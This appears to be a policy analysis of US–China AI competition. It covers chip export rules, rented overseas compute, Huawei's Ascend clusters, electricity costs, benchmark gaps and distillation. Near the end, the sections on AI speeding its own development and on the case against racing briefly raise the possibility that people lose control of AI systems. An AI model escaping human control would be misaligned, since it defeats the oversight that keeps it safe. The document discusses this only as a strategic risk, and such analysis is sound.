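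Rented chips matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters than most chips in China. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips with fast connections to one another. When ChinaTalk counts only clusters suitable for this, rented chips make up a third of China's supply, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April it had doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on distant machines, but engineers can work far from a cluster as long as its chips are close to each other.

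Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found patterns in the weights of models published by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group that match the way Blackwell chips are arranged. This is some evidence that the companies used those chips. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the patterns don't show that the companies used only Nvidia chips, or that they broke the law, since they could have rented the chips.

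### The rule of November 16, 2026

The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that gives a Chinese company access to more than a small amount of compute. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic:

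12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

A company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among connected data centers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get permission. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide controls.

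ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of the rented compute the rule stops will delay China's supply of frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Its headline figure of six months therefore assumes that the rule stops roughly half. Officials will decide applications case by case, and the rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. That exemption could be a large loophole, because one data center company in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, which uses such systems heavily. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States.

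Chinese developers already feel some effects. Oracle canceled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent shortly before the rule appeared. According to people quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Zhipu's next model may be delayed until early 2027 or later, and Moonshot's major releases could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have stockpiles to fall back on.

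The administration may also soften the rule in a deal with Beijing. It issued the rule on the day Trump left for China to meet Xi, and Beijing promised countermeasures. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle path between deal-making and strict enforcement the most likely outcome. Before the rule, IFP expected China's rented compute to grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

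### Each country's share of the world's AI compute

Published estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates the chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented ones. Epoch AI's newer customs-based estimate counts chips by the country where they end up, including those China makes itself. ChinaTalk's April figure also includes chips rented abroad. The highest figure, in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for "frontier" compute but doesn't explain the calculation.

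| Estimate | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71%, counting only five large American companies | just over 5% |
| Location, chips supplied from 2022 to June 2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | just under 10% |
| Access, including rented and smuggled chips, April 2026 (ChinaTalk) | not estimated | 14% |
| "Frontier" compute, early 2026 (MUFG) | 75% | 15% |

The United States' share of the world's new AI compute rose from 60% to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the chips by number over the whole period, but its chips were weaker on average.

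ChinaTalk's estimate that China has 14% of the world's AI compute is probably out of date. It compared China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents with a world total of about 20 million. Nvidia alone is adding about 23 million this year, and if other foreign designers add nearly as many, the world total will pass 60 million by the end of December. China's share would then be about 8% using IFP's estimate of 4.6 million for China, or 10% using the roughly 6 million implied by ChinaTalk's newer figures. China's share has probably fallen since the spring, even though its compute has grown by more than half.

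These figures are very uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's share of the world's compute was 9% to 24%, mostly because smuggling and renting are hard to estimate. A Chinese industry projection points to the lower end. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur project 2,576 exaflops of AI computing power in China this year, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, though it presumably leaves out chips abroad.

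The American lead in compute is large under every method of counting. It is about seven to one when counted by location, and IFP estimates it at about 16 to one for compute used in training.

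## Whether cheap electricity makes up for weaker chips

China can partly make up for its weaker chips by running more of them on cheap electricity. Huawei has built systems that outperform Nvidia's racks but use about four times the power, which China can easily supply. But electricity is a small part of the cost of compute, and Huawei can't make enough chips to use much of that electricity.

### How Huawei links its chips

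Huawei chose this strategy because it expects to stay behind in chipmaking. In a September 2025 keynote, published as *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) predicted that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". Huawei compensates with the SuperPoD, a system in which hundreds or thousands of chips work as one computer.

The first of these, best known as CloudMatrix 384, links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 32 chips each, and the other four hold the switches that pass data between the chips. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which puts 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

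| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per chip | 1.5 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Power per petaflop | 1.87 kW | 0.81 kW |
| Power per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 0.46 kW | 0.25 kW |

Huawei's system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's, each about a third as fast. It is therefore 1.7 times as fast overall and draws 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much per unit of compute. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives a slightly higher figure for power per unit of compute, 2.5 times.

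Part of the extra power goes into the links between chips. Copper cables carry fast signals only over short distances, and Xu said they can connect two cabinets at most. Huawei therefore uses optical links, with 6,912 modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022, but never put it into production because the modules made it too expensive and unreliable and used too much power. Huawei has since improved its optics, and according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила ИИ-систему Atlas 960E SuperPoD на базе UnifiedBus и NPO*, a newer design for 4,096 chips saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts a chip, nearly a tenth of what each chip in CloudMatrix draws.

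Customers are buying these systems. Huawei had deployed more than 300 by September 2025 and, a year later, more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Huawei scheduled it for the fourth quarter of 2026. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the rack Nvidia planned for the same period. It would use 114 times as many chips, so each Nvidia chip would have about 17 times the computing power of a Huawei chip.

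It is also unclear whether anyone is using the full version. Huawei said at its September 2026 conference that Atlas 950 systems were in large-scale commercial use, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). But the system Huawei displayed in July had 1,024 chips, and it was unclear what size customers were running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*.

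### Slower links between distant chips

All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send data to one another at the same time, at 900 gigabytes a second each. CloudMatrix's 384 chips can also do this, at 400 gigabytes a second each. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips because the network would need too many switches and cables. Huawei instead connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system.

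Data takes a short, direct route to a chip in the same rack, but to reach a distant chip it passes through several switches and shares links with other traffic. Huawei's advertised speed of 1 terabyte a second (one way) is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and much less may reach distant chips when every chip is sending. If eight chips had to share a link that could carry only one chip's traffic, each message would take eight times as long. Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to work out how much sharing links slows data in practice.

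Training suffers most, particularly when engineers split one layer of a model across more chips than a rack holds. The chips must then exchange large blocks of data at every step, and they all wait for the slowest message. Data also moves more slowly between Nvidia's racks, at about 100 gigabytes a second per chip, but Nvidia's chips are so much stronger that engineers can keep more of the heavy traffic inside one rack.

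A large system is better suited to running mixtures of experts, a design that many current models use. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, or experts. Engineers can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so that each chip holds fewer of them and the model can use the combined memory bandwidth. The messages between chips are frequent but tiny, so narrow links matter less. Huawei researchers tested this in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) and reported more tokens per unit of rated speed than Nvidia systems produce, according to Tom's Hardware. The comparison is Huawei's own and doesn't account for power or cost.

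Graylin and colleagues conclude that linking more chips is an expensive but workable way to speed up training, but that it does much less to lower the cost per token. This makes sense because a customer who uses five times as many chips has to pay for all of them.

### Training models on Huawei chips

A chip's rated speed matters little if software can't use it. Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, have been in use for nearly two decades, and the leading AI companies constantly find faults for Nvidia to fix. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and has had far fewer demanding users.

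In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. Chinese regulators had encouraged the company to switch to them after the success of its R1 model, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which cites the Financial Times. DeepSeek spent months trying before it went back to Nvidia. Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model* quotes a report that attributed the failure to unstable chips, slow links and immature software. The account comes from three unnamed sources, but later engineering work on Huawei's chips has dealt with much the same problems.

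There have since been several successes. Zhipu trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip*. In June 2026, a team that included Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Feng (2026), *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes less compute than training one from scratch.

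The strongest case came at the end of that month, when the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, also with 1.6 trillion parameters, and said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips (The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*). Meituan didn't name the chipmaker, but 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that Meituan's engineers worked on HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. They cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and got 1.5 times as much useful work from each chip. The cluster eventually processed more than a trillion tokens a day. At that speed, processing the run's 35 trillion training tokens would take about five weeks.

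LongCat-2.0 is a good model, though not the best. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 59.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but behind Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. It did worse on several tests of mathematics and science.

Companies can therefore now train large models on Chinese chips, but doing so still takes more chips and more engineering. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image model trained entirely on Ascend. Its developers had to rebuild part of the software because the original ran only on graphics chips like Nvidia's, and they found that the memory on each chip was the main limit on training. Even running finished models can be difficult. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes two projects that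 moved existing systems from Nvidia chips to Huawei's. Both ran into many failures and hard limits that came from Huawei's chips and software, not from the models.

Huawei is trying to make the move easier. It has published much of CANN's code, and the Ascend 950 supports a programming style closer to Nvidia's. In September, DeepSeek and Huawei released free programming tools for Ascend and a design that links 128 Ascend 950s, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

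The next big test of Huawei's chips is DeepSeek's V5, which the company reportedly plans to train on Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). Liang Wenfeng told investors that training on Chinese chips was one of DeepSeek's biggest bets and had to succeed, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026). In July, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs still trained their best models mostly on Nvidia Blackwells abroad. If Washington's November rule cuts off many rentals of those chips, Huawei's chips are likely to take over more of this work, whether or not they are ready.

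### What electricity adds to the cost

The effect of cheap power on the cost of AI follows from a simple relation:

cost per unit of compute = (chip, building and upkeep costs + electricity used × price) ÷ compute delivered

The table applies it to one chip for one year, using Epoch AI's rough prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, spread over five years. It assumes that both chips run around the clock and that the Huawei chip draws 1.5 kilowatts and the Nvidia chip 2, like the chips in the two systems above. The American power price is 9 cents a kilowatt-hour. Half of that, 4.5 cents, is a little below the 5.6 cents that Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions.

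| Yearly cost | Ascend 950DT, power at 9 cents | Ascend 950DT, power at 4.5 cents | Nvidia B300, power at 9 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Electricity | $1,180 | $590 | $1,580 |
| Total | $5,180 | $4,590 | $9,580 |
| Per petaflop (4-bit arithmetic) | $2,590 | $2,300 | $710 |
| Per TB/s of memory bandwidth | $1,300 | $1,150 | $1,200 |

At the same electricity price, a given computing speed costs 3.7 times as much with Huawei's chips as with Nvidia's. Halving the electricity price for Huawei's chips lowers this to 3.2 times, which closes about a sixth of the gap. Even free electricity would only lower it to 2.8 times.

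The table overstates the importance of electricity because it leaves out servers, buildings and upkeep. If these cost as much as the chips, electricity at 4.5 cents would be only 7% of the cost of running the Huawei chip, and the gap would be about 3.3 times.

Better software would reduce the cost of Huawei's compute more than cheaper electricity would. Based on the figures in the table, free electricity would cut that cost by 23%. Getting 1.5 times as much work from each chip, as Meituan's engineers did, would cut it by a third.

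Memory bandwidth is the exception, because the two chips offer the same bandwidth for the price, so a small difference in running costs can decide which is cheaper. Bandwidth costs 8% more on the Huawei chip when both chips' power is the same price, but 4% less when the Huawei chip's power is half the price. Cheap electricity could make Huawei competitive for serving chatbots and agents, provided that Epoch AI's guess at the chip's price is right and the software works well. This advantage may not last, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips have 22 terabytes a second of bandwidth, against 8 for the B300.

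The comparison is irrelevant to many Chinese companies because they can't legally buy a B300 and bring it into China. If the alternative is a smuggled chip or no chip, paying three times as much for compute may be worth it. Cost matters more to Huawei's foreign customers, who can often choose between Huawei's chip and the B300.

### How much power Huawei's chips need

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year. If each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, together they need:

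1,500,000 × 1.5 kW ≈ 2.3 GW

That is 0.4% of the 543 GW of power plants that China added in 2025, or 2% of the 118 GW that those plants could supply on average. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the share of average supply would still be under 3%.

China could probably power far more chips than this. Nvidia's output for 2026 is worth about 23 million H100-equivalents. To match it with chips like this year's Ascends, Huawei would have to make 39 million of them, and they would need about 58 GW, half of what the plants China added in 2025 can supply on average. That would be a strain, since factories, homes and cars need new power too, but China has built on that scale before. But nobody expects Huawei to make that many chips a year, and the memory shortage alone rules it out for now.

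Extra power can make up for inefficient chips only when a country has plenty of chips. Otherwise, extra power is mainly useful for keeping old chips running longer.

### When power would start to matter

The National Energy Administration expects Chinese data centers to draw about 91 GW on average by 2030, up from 19 GW in 2025, an increase of roughly 14 GW a year. Huawei's chips for 2026 use about a sixth of one year's increase, so its output would have to grow about sixfold, at the same power per chip, to use the full 14 GW.

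Even Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 only approaches that level. Huawei would then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 4.5 million chips if each matched around four H100s, as Epoch AI assumed. If each chip drew 3 kilowatts, twice as much as now, they would need 9 to 13.5 GW. Chips from other Chinese designers would add to that demand, so power could start to limit some sites around 2030. On less optimistic forecasts, this would happen later.

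Imported chips could bring that point forward, but not by much. Chinese companies ordered about 2 million H200s before Beijing stopped most deliveries. At 1.4 kW each, the figure used earlier for an H100, they would need 2.8 GW. They would provide more than twice as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make this year, while using about a quarter more power. Cheap, quickly available electricity would therefore help China most if American export controls ended or failed, because Chinese companies could then install large numbers of good chips while their American rivals waited for grid connections.

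The United States is much closer to its electricity limit. At 2 kilowatts each, the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will make this year need about 12 GW. If three-quarters of them go to American data centers, they will need about 9 GW there. The IEA expects total American electricity demand to grow by about 10 GW a year on average. Nvidia's chips alone could account for nearly all of that growth, before counting Google's and Amazon's. Companies are coping by building private gas plants and replacing older chips, and the IEA's forecast may also be too low.

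Morgan Stanley is more pessimistic and thinks American data centers could be 44 GW short of power within three years, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*. That much power could run 22 million chips at 2 kilowatts each, or nearly four years of Nvidia's present output. Companies would probably respond by ordering fewer chips or putting them in other countries, but the shortage would still slow American growth far more than Chinese growth.

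American companies can also get more compute from the power they already have by replacing older chips, an option China mostly lacks. Nvidia's chips this year average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, so at 2 kilowatts each they do about 2.7 times as much work per kilowatt as an H100. A company that replaces its H100s can nearly triple its compute without new power. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. Huawei's chips will improve too, but from a lower base and on a less advanced manufacturing process.

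If the American lead in compute is seven to one, a power shortage would have to leave about six of every seven American chips idle to erase it. A much smaller shortage could still affect the most advanced models, because the huge sites where companies train them are the hardest to connect to the grid. China can build a site of that size quickly, but its companies would also need enough good chips to fill it.

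## How compute turns into capability and strategic advantage

The best Chinese AI models are roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, even though China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Chinese labs make up much of the difference with efficient designs, published research and distillation. But labs also need compute for work that model scores don't measure, such as running experiments and large numbers of AI agents. This work will matter most if AI soon speeds up its own development.

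### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually express the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They test the models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. For each Chinese model, they find the first American model that did as well and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, using a statistical method that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the index figure for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method and adds tests that developers can't see in advance. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro this way, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an earlier Zhipu model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI)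 gave models 70 short hacking tasks.

Other evaluators compare open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used data on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The engineer Sebastian Raschka scores every model on one fixed version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

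| Evaluator | Models compared with the American frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, in Ahmed | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking only | 5 and 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Best open-weight models, data to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
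| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days |

Some of the evaluators have their own interests. Mozilla campaigns for open models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, because CAISI reported a widening gap while independent measurements showed a steady one. But CAISI next reported a smaller gap, which doesn't fit well with an agenda to make China look weak.

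Private tests tend to show a larger gap between Chinese and American models than public tests do. On CAISI's PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, they scored 75% and 81%. Developers can prepare for public tests, and according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. American labs do this too, but labs that are behind have more reason to.

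Artificial Analysis' rankings changed in a similar way. Its Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in July, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth with 55 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of the index built mostly on private datasets, where K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Ahmed. Fable 5.2 is also a newer model, so the private tests explain only part of the difference.

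The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3 took first place in a web-page coding ranking based on people's preferences, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. It solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Chinese models also do worse on complete cyberattacks than on short hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome software that runs web code. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 did complete the attack in one of ten attempts, although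 the simulated network had no active defenders.

Chinese state media prefer percentages, which make the gap look small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index. If a test is too easy, models many months apart can score within a few percent of each other. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but on PortBench the same two models scored 42% and 80%.

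Gaps measured from release dates may understate the American lead. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement in April. Such gaps also measure how long ago American models reached China's current level, which can be shorter than the time China needs to reach the current American level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind in July, but that Chinese labs would not match Mythos Preview until around the end of December, almost nine months after its announcement.

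### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in compute

A large difference in compute can produce a fairly short delay because AI progresses so quickly:

delay in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that it grows tenfold a year at the leading labs. A lab with a seventh of the leader's compute would then be about 10 months behind, and a lab with a sixteenth would be about 14 months behind. Liang Wenfeng reportedly said DeepSeek has about a twentieth, which would put it about 16 months behind. His own estimate of the gap was 12 to 18 months. Slower growth would make all these delays longer.

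A six-month gap corresponds to a compute ratio of only about three to one. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and by one estimate 16 times as much for training. Chinese labs therefore seem to make up the remaining factor of two to five in other ways.

Efficient design lets a lab get more out of the same chips. Moonshot developed a technique that matches the performance of a standard design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That is like having 1.25 times as many chips, and three gains of that size would nearly double a lab's effective compute. But Moonshot published the technique, so American labs can use it too. Efficiency only narrows the gap when Chinese labs have methods that American labs lack or don't use.

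Published research saves Chinese labs from repeating one another's experiments. Zhipu's GLM-5 uses a method from DeepSeek that processes only the most relevant parts of a long text, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. American labs keep more of their methods secret, but everyone else can still see from their products what is possible, and reaching a known goal takes fewer resources than finding a new one.

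Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a lab benefit from compute that a rival has already used. A lab can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, The Korea Times reported. The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

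In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index in the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could training for the kinds of task in the index. Distillation alone is unlikely to explain Kimi K3's first place in web-page coding, since K3 beat the models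 it would have learned from. American labs are strengthening their defenses against distillation, which will provide a better test. If the official is right, the gap should soon widen, even without new chip controls.

### What compute buys beyond a single model

Leading labs now use little of their compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pre-training fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5% to 55%. Post-training used to take little compute, but labs now have models attempt difficult tasks repeatedly and reward the successes, which can use almost any number of chips.

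Compute also limits how many ideas researchers can try. Suppose testing one idea takes 1,000 chips for a week. A lab with 20,000 chips, about what DeepSeek reportedly has, could test at most 20 ideas a week, and a lab with 400,000 could test 400. Most ideas fail, so the larger lab would probably find more good ones. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, says the chip shortage also makes it harder for Chinese labs to hire people from the United States, where researchers can experiment more freely. Chinese labs also pay only about an eighth as much as American ones.

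A good model is of limited use to a company that can't run many copies of it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. At 64 chips per copy, 20,000 chips could run about 310 copies, and 400,000 could run 6,250. Each copy can serve many people or agents at once, so the larger supply of chips could serve about 20 times as many. K3.1 Pro also needs more computing per task than most models, since it wrote 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 87 million.

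AI research done by AI combines all these uses of compute. Agents need chips to think and write code, and more chips to run the experiments they design. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun using their best models to help train the next ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, and Chinese developers also say their models speed up their research. If two countries had equally good models, the one with seven times the compute could run about seven times as many AI researchers along with their experiments.

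### If AI soon speeds up its own development

In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months would matter far more than it does now. Suppose AI triples the pace of research at an American lab, and does the same at a Chinese lab six months later. In those six months, the American lab makes as much progress as it used to make in 18. The Chinese lab then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but that gap now represents three times as much progress as before. With less compute, the Chinese lab would probably speed up less and fall further behind.

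The chips already installed would matter most in this case, because new chip factories take years to build. China's cheap electricity would help it little, while American companies would want to run all their chips and might not have enough electricity. The United States would gain, provided that people stayed in control of the AI systems.

The lead might not be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites skeptics who say that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Spies might steal the advances, and a nuclear power might find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Self-improvement could also spread from software to chipmaking and factories. China's industry and power plants would then become much more valuable, but only once China had very capable AI of its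 own.

### If progress stays steady into the 2030s

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that forecasts have moved much earlier since then, but progress could still be gradual for another decade. If so, the chips that China learns to make would matter more than those it can rent or smuggle now.

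American export controls would probably preserve the US lead for the rest of this decade. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. After that, more Chinese memory and perhaps Chinese EUV machines could ease the shortage. Electricity would then matter more, which would favor China. Beijing's decision to protect its chip industry instead of buying every available H200 makes the most sense if the shortage does ease. The United States would gain first, and China could catch up in the 2030s if its chips improved faster than Nvidia's.

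### If wide use matters more than the best model

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says the two countries are running "very different races", with American companies selling closed models and Chinese ones giving away cheap, efficient models. Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads. If most of AI's benefits come from ordinary use in offices and factories, a model that is six months behind may be good enough, especially if it is cheaper. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of CAISI's seven tests.

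Foreign users can also run Chinese models on their own chips, so China can spread its models abroad without using its own scarce compute. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips for its tests. But many users couldn't run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves and would have to pay a company to do it.

Widely used AI models don't always earn much revenue. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models, were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. Yet closed-model companies took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That money helps American companies pay for their next models.

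For wide use of AI, chips matter mainly for running models, where Huawei is closest to Nvidia. Cheap electricity helps a little by lowering running costs. China would gain most in manufacturing and in countries that can't afford American models. But the United States has far more compute for serving users, so it could also lead in wide use if its companies adopted AI as quickly as Chinese ones do.

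### The argument for a longer American lead

In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Qian quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to leave time for safety work. If American labs led by six months and then advanced at half the Chinese pace, they would lose their lead in a year. The lead may last longer, because Chinese labs that rely on distillation and on following American products would also slow down.

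Chip controls are the most obvious way to extend the lead, since China can't quickly replace the chips it loses. Under the formula above, with the same tenfold growth, halving a Chinese lab's compute would set it back by about three and a half months. That delay is useful but modest, given that the controls also give Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

Qian's main objection is that nobody knows how long a lead needs to be. Qian asked people in Washington who favored stricter controls, and none had a clear answer. Many Americans fear Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier, such as electricity and a supposed wave of scientists returning to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If such fears keep growing, no lead will seem long enough to allow a slowdown.

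Some people also cite evidence that China is catching up as a reason not to slow AI development. After Kimi K3 appeared, White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing it with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to AGI is dangerous even for the country that starts ahead. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A race would also raise the risk of war. Governments might hand more decisions to machines, including decisions about nuclear weapons. They can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength. A country that feared falling permanently behind might attack while it still could. Companies in a hurry would also spend less time on safety, and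 people could lose control of AI altogether, in which case neither country would win.

If the United States held back in the AI race, China could win, depending on what China does. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, though a shortage of chips may explain some of its restraint.

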